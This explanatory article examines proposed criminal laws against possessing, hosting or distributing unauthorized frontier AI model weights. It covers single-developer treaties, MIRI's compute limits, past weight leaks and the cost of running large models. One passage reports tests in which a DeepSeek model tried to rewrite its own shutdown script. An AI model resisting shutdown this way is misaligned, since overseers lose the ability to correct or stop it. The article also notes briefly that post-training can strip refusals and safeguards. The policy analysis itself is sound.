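# Criminal laws against possessing, hosting or sharing unauthorized frontier AI models

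## Model weights and the proposal for a single authorized developer

A criminal law against unauthorized frontier AI models would make it an offense to possess, host or share the files of certain frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The idea follows from a proposal for a treaty under which a single international body develops such models and every member state forbids everyone else to train them. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware, which a government can search for, but the finished model is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy. A state that bans the training still has to decide whether to leave the copies alone, act against the services that store and run them, or make it a crime to possess one.

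### Weights, training and inference

The files hold the model's weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes these as the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier developers, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. A single weight means nothing by itself, but a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and together they are the part of the system that costs so much to produce.

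Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random weights and has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout a huge body of text. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Developers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per training token. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, that gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

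Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. It leaves the weights unchanged and takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so the same model uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce a thousand-token answer. Training the model took as much computation as producing thirty billion such answers.

Post-training is further training of an existing model, for example to make it follow instructions, to teach it a company's own documents, or to remove its refusals. Post-training the 100-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens uses a thousandth of the computation of the original run, though developers' own post-training can use much more. The result is a derivative model, a new set of files that keeps nearly everything the original run produced.

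American frontier developers have mostly kept their weights private. Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that they run the models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model, by contrast, has weights that the public can download and run. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer or tighten a safeguard overnight, but loses that control once the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, points out that nobody can recall released weights and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by post-training.

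### One developer and a moratorium on the rest

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty body that would be the only organization in the world developing advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for systems that match or beat people at most valuable work.) They think a model can improve so fast during training that an audit of the finished system would not be enough. Oversight would have to start earlier, and they see no way to make it strict enough without concentrating the work in one facility and stopping it everywhere else.

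The member states would impose a moratorium on training runs above a set amount of computing. Each member would order the cloud companies on its territory to prevent runs over the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is feasible because those companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. Members would verify one another's enforcement. In the longer term they would also monitor AI chips, for example through a directory, and deny chips and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP at 2023 levels of computing, and it would fall as developers learned to get the same capability from less computing. The 100-billion-weight model would exceed the 2023 limit sixfold. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal.

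How far this extends to finished models is unclear. Hausenloy and colleagues list "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else" among the features of their exclusive developer, which on a natural reading covers files as well as training runs, but none of their enforcement steps covers files. Those steps deal with computing jobs, chips and chip factories, and they mention imprisonment only for the consortium's own scientists who break their non-disclosure agreements. The omission is deliberate, since Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside the legislative strategies and rules that a ban would need. They sketch only a path to a ban, in which the United States and a small group of other countries would adopt national moratoriums that could later become the basis of a treaty. They neither propose a possession offense nor rule one out. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals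 from the same month, also gives the consortium the task of preventing others from illegally *developing* advanced AI, which again does not cover someone who only holds a copy.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a more concrete design, modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organization that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. The author calls the research note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, aiming for at least a short monopoly so that the developer could slow down or pause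 at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it.

The note's summary says members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty at the end of the note lets a member train above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves and can verify that the new model is not meaningfully gaining the ability to automate AI research. The limit is also a thousand times the 2023 figure. Training the 100-billion-weight model that MAGIC would have outlawed takes less than one percent of that compute.

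Under Forethought's proposal, the project would encrypt the weights, if the technology allows, and divide the pieces among the founding members, so that nobody could decrypt a model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The project could also decide, by a supermajority, to publish a model's weights. This would complicate any criminal law on possession, because a person could lawfully hold a copy of a published model but not of a related unreleased one, and the two files might look much the same to them.

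Both designs, like the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has written, put most of their weight on controlling training.

### Where unauthorized weights would come from

Unauthorized weights are those of a frontier-scale model that someone trained outside the authorized developer or took from it without permission. Many would already exist when the law took effect, because developers have been publishing strong models for years. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and those of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according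 to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Without a grandfather clause, which would exempt what already existed, a possession offense could make some of these users offenders as soon as it took effect.

The best published models are also only months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched the best open-weight model's score on a composite index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. As Raschka notes, developers may have had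 private models at these levels sooner, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer. Epoch AI, a research group that uses its own capability index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

The lag varies a lot between tasks, which a single figure hides. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, ahead of two leading closed models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 71.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, the Kimi model scored 35.7, against 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra.

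The lag also depends on the frontier continuing to advance, and a moratorium is meant to slow that advance. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the consortium begin by experimenting with the largest models of 2023, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, and stop building whenever it could not prove its work safe. Meanwhile, models that people had already downloaded would stay as capable as they were, and post-training might well improve them. For a while, one of these older models might be the best that an ordinary person could run.

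As of early December 2026, the United States has no general ban on publishing model weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in October that there was no blanket ban even on Chinese weights. Amazon has since published Ergo for anyone to download. The disclosure rule that the administration was considering in November would leave open-weight models legal.

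Theft or a leak from the authorized developer would add copies that nobody meant to release. Hausenloy and colleagues worry about both, and propose isolated networks, background checks and teams that work in separate compartments. Forethought is more concerned that outside states might steal a model and use it to build something more advanced and less safe. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists the unauthorized removal of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", alongside loss of control over the model. All these measures concern the developer and its security, and they don't address people who receive the file later, who may not have hacked a computer or broken a promise to get it.

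States outside the treaty, most obviously China, could keep training models and let their companies publish them. Forethought would encourage China to join but does not list it as a founder, because it presumes the United States would not accept that. Countries that kept training without permission would lose AI-related trade under Forethought's plan and access to chips under MAGIC. Either sanction might deter or delay the next model, but neither affects a finished one, which a person in a member state can download even if the two countries have no trade agreement.

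Finally, someone inside a member state could train a model in secret. Checks at cloud companies catch people who rent computing but miss those who own chips. According to Hausenloy and colleagues, most commercial buyers could get these chips in 2023, and almost nobody tracked them. They cite an estimate that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably about 30, could then assemble enough computing to train a state-of-the-art model. They expected that number to grow as chips got cheaper, and they concede that a limit based on computing may stop working if advanced models become small and cheap to build. The secret trainer would already be guilty of breaking the moratorium, so a separate offense covering the weights would matter more for anyone who received the model afterwards, or when investigators found the files but could not prove who had made them.

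### Possessing, hosting and distributing

Ergo is legal, but its ordinary uses illustrate the possible offenses. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can download Ergo's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share models, and run them on their own hardware. An engineer who downloads the weights to an office server possesses them, even if she never runs the model. Hugging Face hosts them because it stores the files for others to download. Hosting also covers a cloud company that rents out the computers on which a model runs. If the engineer copies the weights onto a drive and gives it to a friend at another firm, she distributes them.

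These acts overlap. A site that offers a file for download both stores it and makes it available, so a prosecutor could describe the same conduct as hosting or as distribution. The engineer also had to possess the folder before she could give it away. Merely using a model may fall outside all of these acts. Someone who queries a model through a company's website receives text but not the weights, so a possession offense would not cover a person who used an unauthorized model on a server abroad. The law would have to address use separately.

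Of the people such laws would cover, hosts are the easiest to find. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that anyone who wanted an outlawed model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all within reach of an American ban. It concedes that offshore facilities are much harder to reach. The argument is also much weaker for someone who downloaded the files before the ban and owns a machine that can run them.

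## What a ban on training leaves unreached

A ban on training covers the computation that produces a model's weights. Someone who already has the weights and only runs them does not break the ban, whether the file came from a public website or a thief. A law on the weights themselves is worth considering only if that person can do something dangerous with them, or can use them to get around the ban with fewer resources than training a model from scratch would take.

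### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California group whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four of them (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out a draft treaty article by article, with a commentary. Unlike the single-developer designs, the treaty would stop frontier training for everyone, possibly for decades. The draft mentions a jointly monitored development project only as one of the conditions that might justify lifting the halt. But a single-developer design could impose much the same rules on everyone else, so the draft is a fair test of what such a ban would cover.

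The limits depend on the amount of computing and on whether the developer starts from an existing model:

| Computing used (FLOP) | Training a new model | Post-training an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

A run of 10²² FLOP could train a small model, with a billion weights, on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Anyone who wants to use more computing than that must first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computing. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both agree in writing, and they check that the run uses only methods on an approved list.

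The lower limit for post-training is meant to cover models that already exist. The draft counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so a company couldn't take a 2025 model, call further work on it a new project and claim the tenfold larger allowance. Scher and colleagues describe all these numbers as best guesses. They set the upper limit a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), which was near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a buffer for better algorithms.

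Article IV of the draft requires a government that discovers a training run over the limit to report and halt it. The article doesn't mention the weights the run has already produced, and it places no duty on anyone who has a copy.

### Models published before the ban

Companies that published strong models before the treaty committed no offense, since the training was lawful at the time. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The number is almost certainly higher now, after well over a year of further releases. Many of these models' weights are public, so Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from using them. They think it is feasible, however, to stop people from making large changes to them through post-training.

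The commentary gives this view in one sentence, but the rest of the draft suggests why it treats the two acts so differently. A copy of a model can be stored on any disk, but large-scale post-training occupies many AI chips for weeks, and the inspectors monitor AI chips. The draft lets people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in an unregistered cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster needs 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

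At that rate, a violator could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days and double it in five months, so "feasible" looks optimistic. By contrast, few people would spend two years on a secret training run that might fail. Smaller changes fall below the limit. Post-training the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is too little to involve the inspectors, and removing a model's refusals usually takes much less. The limit could hold back people who want to make an old model far more capable, but it would do little to stop those who only want it to refuse fewer requests.

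### What a violator saves by starting from weights

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues, which is four times the treaty's limit for a new model. Suppose someone in a member state wants a version of R1 with better skills in a dangerous field, and plans to use the full 10²³ FLOP that the draft allows for post-training. Someone who already has the weights can do this in 73 days on 16 H100s. Without the weights, they would first have to repeat the original run, which takes 40 times as much computing as the post-training and would last eight years on the same chips. Finishing that run in 73 days would take 640 H100s, which would cost about $20 million at 2025 prices and would have to be hidden from inspectors.

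In practice, full post-training of R1 would be difficult on the small cluster. Its 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which can hold R1's 671 billion weights but not everything else that full post-training keeps in memory. The violator would have to train a small set of added weights instead, or accept a slower run, but the expensive part, training R1 itself, is already done.

The limit would probably have stopped some important work. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, and the difference between the two models' compute totals suggests that this step took several times 10²³ FLOP, though this is rough because both totals are rounded. A rule that blocks a step like that is worth having, even if it misses many smaller ones.

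The saving shrinks as research makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If it continued, training a new model as good as R1 would fit under the 10²⁴ FLOP limit after about fifteen months and would need no more than 10²³ FLOP after a little less than three and a half years. By then, R1's weights would save a violator very little computing. But Scher and colleagues want to stop this trend, so the draft treaty also bans research into better algorithms. The more effective that ban is, the longer old weights will stay useful to someone who wants to violate the rest of the treaty.

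Someone with the weights can also leave the model unchanged and train another model on its output, such as worked solutions or computer code, which developers call distillation. Generating 10 billion tokens with the 100-billion-weight model takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but this falls outside the draft's definition of a training run because it changes no weights. Training a model a tenth of the size on those tokens takes another 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, again with no oversight. The smaller model will usually be weaker than the original, so distillation is better at spreading a capability than at extending it.

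A model that can automate research by designing and running experiments might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the chips its owner cannot get. Scher and colleagues focus on training but make this possibility one of two exceptions.

### When running a model is the danger

The other exception is a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Scher and colleagues concede that if such a model existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training, using more invasive controls than those in their draft. They therefore argue that the world must stop before anyone trains one. Their tolerance of published models thus depends on a judgment about how dangerous those models were in 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

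A few months before the draft treaty, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) described the same dependence more generally in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. All three also worked on the treaty, so this isn't independent support. They distinguish between the powers to restrict training, post-training and inference, and argue that which of these a government needs depends on which models already exist. Limits on training matter most while the dangerous models have yet to be trained. If existing models already pose a risk, a government may also have to restrict how people modify and run them. Once dangerous systems have been trained, Barnett and colleagues expect the focus to move to inference and limits on training to become less relevant.

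They hope to keep consumer computers out of any monitoring, but that won't be possible if sufficiently advanced models have spread or if dangerous work comes to need very little computing power.

Barnett and colleagues also rated how ready the technology for each measure was. They gave restricting the open release of models their top rating, for measures that face no technological hurdles. They gave monitoring or restricting consumer computers the lowest, for measures that lack even a working prototype. The ratings don't cover law and politics, where restricting releases may be very hard, but they do suggest that a government could act on publishers far more easily than on the people who download a model afterwards. Barnett and colleagues consider limits on open release essential to most plans for a halt, because a model that spreads could become impossible to control. Their six measures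 against proliferation include models that run only on particular hardware and better security for weights, but not a penalty for holding a copy.

Neither work supplies a test for when a model has become too dangerous for people to keep. Barnett and colleagues think that defining capability thresholds still needs significant effort. A legislature that wanted to tolerate today's published models and outlaw later ones would need such a threshold or a cruder cutoff, such as a date.

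### Leaks and secret projects

MIRI's draft can postpone the question of inference because nobody would be building frontier models, but a treaty that authorizes a developer to build them cannot. If Forethought's project succeeded, for instance, it would have deliberately created a model that could automate AI research, and the security around the weights would be the only protection against its use by others.

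If those weights leaked, the training ban would not help, because the developer had permission to train the model. Theft or trade-secret law might cover whoever took the file, but under limits like MIRI's, someone who later received a copy could run the model freely and post-train it with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, governments would then need controls on inference. Leaks are the strongest reason, among all the sources of unauthorized weights, for a law that covers the file, because the model would be the most capable in existence and no one would have broken the training ban.

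A training ban works best against a secret project inside a member state. The draft treaty presumes that unauthorized development over the limit aims at superintelligence, so the parties don't have to argue about what the project was for. Its tools for catching the developer include inspections, chip sales records and whistleblower protections.

All of these measures, however, target a training project while it is under way. Once the run is over, the owner can return the chips to lawful work and pass the weights to people who had no part in the training. Arresting the developer then removes at most one copy of the model. How much this matters depends mostly on when the project is discovered. If inspectors find the cluster halfway through the run, there may be no finished model to share, and a separate offense of possessing or sharing one would add little.

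### Models from outside the treaty

Coalition members' criminal laws can do little about a developer in a state that never joined. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that such a state might produce a model more capable than any available inside the coalition, and that this would make inference more dangerous. Its main proposal is to deny AI chips to states outside the coalition. It argues that a country without large numbers of these chips couldn't train frontier models in a reasonable time or run existing ones at a competitive cost. If that fails, the coalition could impose sanctions, ban imports of AI services, interfere with the project through cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, destroy the hardware or the model.

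The argument about running costs doesn't apply to published weights. A user in a member state who downloads a foreign model can run it on chips that are legal there. A ban on imported services might not cover a free file either, since nobody provides the user with a service after the download. Denying chips to outsiders would also work only gradually. The MIRI team expects their existing stock to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but in the meantime its owners could keep training and publishing models.

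The size of this source depends mainly on China. MIRI's draft makes China one of the two founding members of its executive council, so the ban would cover Chinese developers from the start. Forethought's plan begins without China, so Chinese developers could still do whatever Beijing allowed.

Beijing has sent mixed signals in 2026. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. In a speech later that month, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads the speech as evidence that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. Webster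 also points out that Beijing could have blocked the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 but allowed them, so officials evidently found the risk acceptable. A cyber threat to China's own interests might change that. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would, because China already watches its internet closely.

In October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies at once, though the public could comment on the draft until November 15. According to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026), the restrictions would apply to models with more than two trillion parameters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026)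 reports that the rules would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

The draft restricts open releases much less than these limits suggest. It exempts technology that is already public, including through open-source release. New open releases would get automatic licenses, and a ministry spokesperson promised in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026) that approval would come more or less on filing. Within a week of the announcement, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release their models openly and license them abroad. Catherine Thorbecke, in her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interprets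 the message as Beijing not shutting off the supply but showing that it could.

DeepSeek has since announced its own limits. Its December 3 policy, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), commits the company to open weights but requires a separate approval before it publishes any. DeepSeek will compare each model with the best open model and the leading closed ones in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will release models weaker than the best open one under standard procedures. If a model matches or beats the best open one, the company must reduce the risks, test the model without external safety filters and get an ethics committee's consent. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any of the four areas, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if an analysis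 shows a margin of safety.

In tests by Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them. The filters run on DeepSeek's servers and don't come with a download, so someone with the file has the version that made more attempts.

DeepSeek's policy leaves much to expert judgment, and the company can change it. Together with the October draft, the policy suggests that Chinese developers will keep releasing model weights, perhaps holding back their strongest models. Members of a treaty without China could expect new open models somewhat behind the frontier, and they would have no control over how far behind.

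### Whether old weights lose their importance

The worst case for a treaty built on a monopoly is an outside model that overtakes the authorized developer. Once someone else was ahead, the developer could hardly justify slowing down at dangerous moments, as Forethought wants it to, and members might leave the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a treaty that caps training compute might end, and notes that such a cap wouldn't pause progress, since data and algorithms keep improving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a fundamental change of circumstances can justify withdrawal if the parties did not foresee it. Finke thinks a likely example is an outside state with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members, though it may be hard to call this unforeseen after so much discussion. Finke also recommends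 letting members leave on four months' notice, so that they have time to stay ahead of an outsider that is catching up.

A law on weights could discourage people in member states from using the outside model, which would protect the authorized developer's position at home. But it would not slow the outside state down, and the fear of losing to that state is what would drive members out.

There is also a case for leaving old weights alone, because they stay the same while the authorized developer keeps improving its methods. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then after two years the developer can do nine times as much with the same computing, without adding chips. A model close to the frontier in 2026 would then be a poor tool for anyone hoping to compete. China's commerce ministry reasons similarly about exports and promises to take technologies off its list once they fall behind.

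The argument that existing models matter less as the frontier advances is convincing about competition but much less so about harm. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen will be just as able to do so in five years, however far the frontier has moved. The risk falls only if defenses improve, for instance because the authorized developer lets others use its newer models to find and fix weaknesses.

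The argument also depends on a developer continuing to build more capable models. Forethought's project would do so, at least between pauses. Under MIRI's halt nobody would, and the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose might stop too, so the best published models could remain near the frontier for years. And if the authorized developer's newest model leaked, the leaked copy would be at the frontier when it got out.

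## Copying weights and running them

A person needs a copy of an outlawed model's weights and hardware that can run them to use the model. The copy costs almost nothing, but the hardware for the largest models costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which makes it tempting for governments to control the chips instead of the files.

### File sizes and transfer times

A weight file's size is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used for each. Developers used to publish most models at 16 bits per weight, but many now use 4, which cuts the file to a quarter of the size and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second, which many households can buy, can transfer that in about 67 minutes.

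Kimi K3 is about three times as large, with 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format, according to Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which is a little more than 4 bits per weight because the format also stores scaling factors. The model still fits on one 2-terabyte portable drive.

| Model | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
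|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest LLaMA (2023), 16 bits | 121 GB | 2.7 hours | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Trillion weights, 4 bits | 500 GB | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 1,560 GB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |

These times assume that the sender can send data at the line's full speed and that nobody else is using the line. Even at half the speed, someone could download K3 overnight. At its release, K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the time.

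Many people download such files. In early 2026, the Hugging Face listing for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), an earlier family of trillion-weight models, showed 220,000 downloads for one version and 96,300 for another. Smaller models are downloaded far more often. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month. Download counts are a poor guide to how many people have a model, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and copies shared privately aren't counted. But if only one download in a hundred left a lasting copy, there would be more than 30,000 new copies of gpt-oss-120b every month.

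Users also repackage the models they download. Unsloth AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking-GGUF* offers one Kimi model in many versions, from the full 16 bits per weight down to 2, that total 16.9 terabytes. Anyone searching for copies of the original would have to recognize all of these versions.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered researchers its four LLaMA models, which had between 7 and 65 billion weights. Applicants had to accept a noncommercial license. According to CyberScoop, Meta decided on each applicant separately. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news account of the leak, reports that a link to the whole package appeared a week later on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

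The link used BitTorrent, a system that splits a file into pieces, which downloaders then send to one another. No central server holds the file, so there is none to shut down. Several torrents were soon circulating, and someone proposed adding a link to one of them to Meta's page for the model. Other users put copies on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Meta responded with takedown requests. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated March 20, a contractor complained about one GitHub repository, llama-dl, and said that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub therefore applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. But the notice came 17 days after the leak and could not remove the torrents. At 16 bits per weight, the four models total about 236 GB, which a fast home connection can download in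 half an hour.

Two years later, Hugging Face still hosted an unofficial copy of the smallest model. Huggyllama's page, *llama 7B*, recorded 193,615 downloads in one month, and users had built 590 adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behavior) for it. The largest model was still available there in September 2026, on the page *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF*, with 270 downloads in the previous month. Both pages carry a notice that visitors should use the files only if Meta has granted them access, a condition that relies on the visitor's honesty.

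The survival of copies of the original LLaMA doesn't prove that nobody could have removed them. Meta had little to gain from pursuing them after July 2023, when it began publishing LLaMA's successors for commercial use. No police force was looking for the files, and the people who downloaded them risked at most a civil claim.

Mistral, a French developer, made even less effort to get its model back. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan to a model with 70 billion weights. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mensch played down the leak, calling the model old, and suggested on its Hugging Face page that the uploader might credit Mistral. LLaMA was probably also leaked by someone its developer had trusted with access.

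A developer that deletes published weights within hours can still be too late to stop them from being copied. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it the same day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that by then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft had released this model itself, but a developer would have no more time to act if a thief published its model openly.

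MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC (NTIA–2023–0009)* (2024), a submission to the U.S. government, concluded that there is probably no way to regain control of weights once they are widely available. It made exceptions for models built to run only on particular hardware and models that resist further training on dangerous tasks, but developers have to add either protection before the weights get out.

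### Why recall fails

If N copies of a model exist and the authorities remove each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they remove all of them is p^N. For p = 0.99 and N = 1,000, that chance is about one in 23,000, and on average ten copies survive. For the authorities to have an even chance of removing all 1,000, their probability of missing any given copy would have to be only about one in 1,400.

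The chance of removing every copy is much higher just after a theft, when there are few of them. If the thief has made three copies, the same 99 percent success rate gives a 97 percent chance of removing them all, and the chance stays above one half for up to 68 copies. Finding a thief within hours is therefore more useful than searching very thoroughly a month later.

The assumption of independence is wrong, and it makes recall look harder than it is. A site that decides to remove a model can delete many copies at once, as GitHub did. If one site held all 1,000 copies and complied with probability 0.99, the chance of removing them all would be 0.99.

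Copies also differ in how easy they are to find, which lowers the authorities' chance of removing all of them for a given average removal rate. Suppose the authorities are certain to remove 990 copies from public sites but have only an even chance of finding each of the other ten, which are on hidden drives. The average removal rate is then 99.5 percent, but the chance of removing every copy is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If each copy had a 99.5 percent chance of being removed, the chance of removing them all would be almost seven times higher.

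The calculation also treats N as fixed, but anyone with a surviving copy can make another thousand, so the authorities would have to keep searching indefinitely. A recall could probably work only before a leak became public.

### What a ban can still change

Most potential users would never look for a model on a hidden drive. Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people from using existing copies, but they accept that ending the services around a model can make it much less accessible. They contrast two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company couldn't reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b in the same way, though sites could stop offering it.

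Running a large model also requires software adapted to it. In July 2026, a user described setting up Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* in a post on the model's Hugging Face page. The user first tried vLLM, a popular program for running models, but a fault in its K3 version used about 130 GB of memory on each chip instead of the expected 98, leaving too little for the computation. A special version of another program, SGLang, ran K3 after two further fixes. If a ban led the developers of such programs to stop supporting a model, newcomers would have less help solving these problems, but anyone with a working setup could keep using the old version.

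A ban would probably change business use the most. A bank can't easily run an outlawed model for years without its auditors, its staff or a supplier finding out, and it has more to lose than a hobbyist. Sharma notes that K3's license already requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Their lawyers therefore have to review the model's legal terms even without a ban.

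Holders of an old copy would also have trouble getting a better one. Sharma argues that countries adopting Chinese models depend less on the weights they already have than on the next release, which only the developer can supply. LLaMA's history seems to support this. Its largest version remained available for years, but by 2026 hardly anyone wanted it because newer models were much better. Old copies lose their appeal in this way only as long as developers keep improving their models.

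### Memory, speed and cost for one user

K3 is much harder to run than to download. The chips have to read weights from memory for every token they produce, which is quick only if the weights are in fast memory attached to the chips. To reduce this work, K3 divides most of its weights into 896 groups, called experts, and uses only 16 of them, plus some shared weights, for each token. Each token therefore uses only 104 billion weights, but the next one may use different experts, so all 2.8 trillion weights have to stay in memory.

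The user who posted the K3 setup had 16 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 GB of memory each, or 2,256 GB in total. The weights took up 103 GB on each chip. Another 8 GB per chip went to the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text processed so far. The cache had room for about 309,000 tokens, and longer documents or additional users take up more of that space.

The system produced 16.8 tokens per second for a single request, which is faster than most people read. Running all day, it would generate about 1.45 million tokens, or roughly a million words of English, which is plenty for one person who wants help with a dangerous project.

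Running the weights is also expensive for one person. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, and H200s, which have more memory, cost more. Even at the H100 price, the hardware costs $19 an hour when spread over three years, or about $315 per million tokens for a single user who runs it continuously. Electricity and repairs would add to the cost.

Processing several requests at once lowers the cost per token, because the chips can read a group of weights once and use it for all of them. With 54 requests at a time, the same system produced 147 tokens per second. The hardware cost fell to about $36 per million tokens, but the typical request took 60 seconds instead of 28. Kargwal reports in *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for efficient use, four times as many as this user had.

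### Thousands of agents

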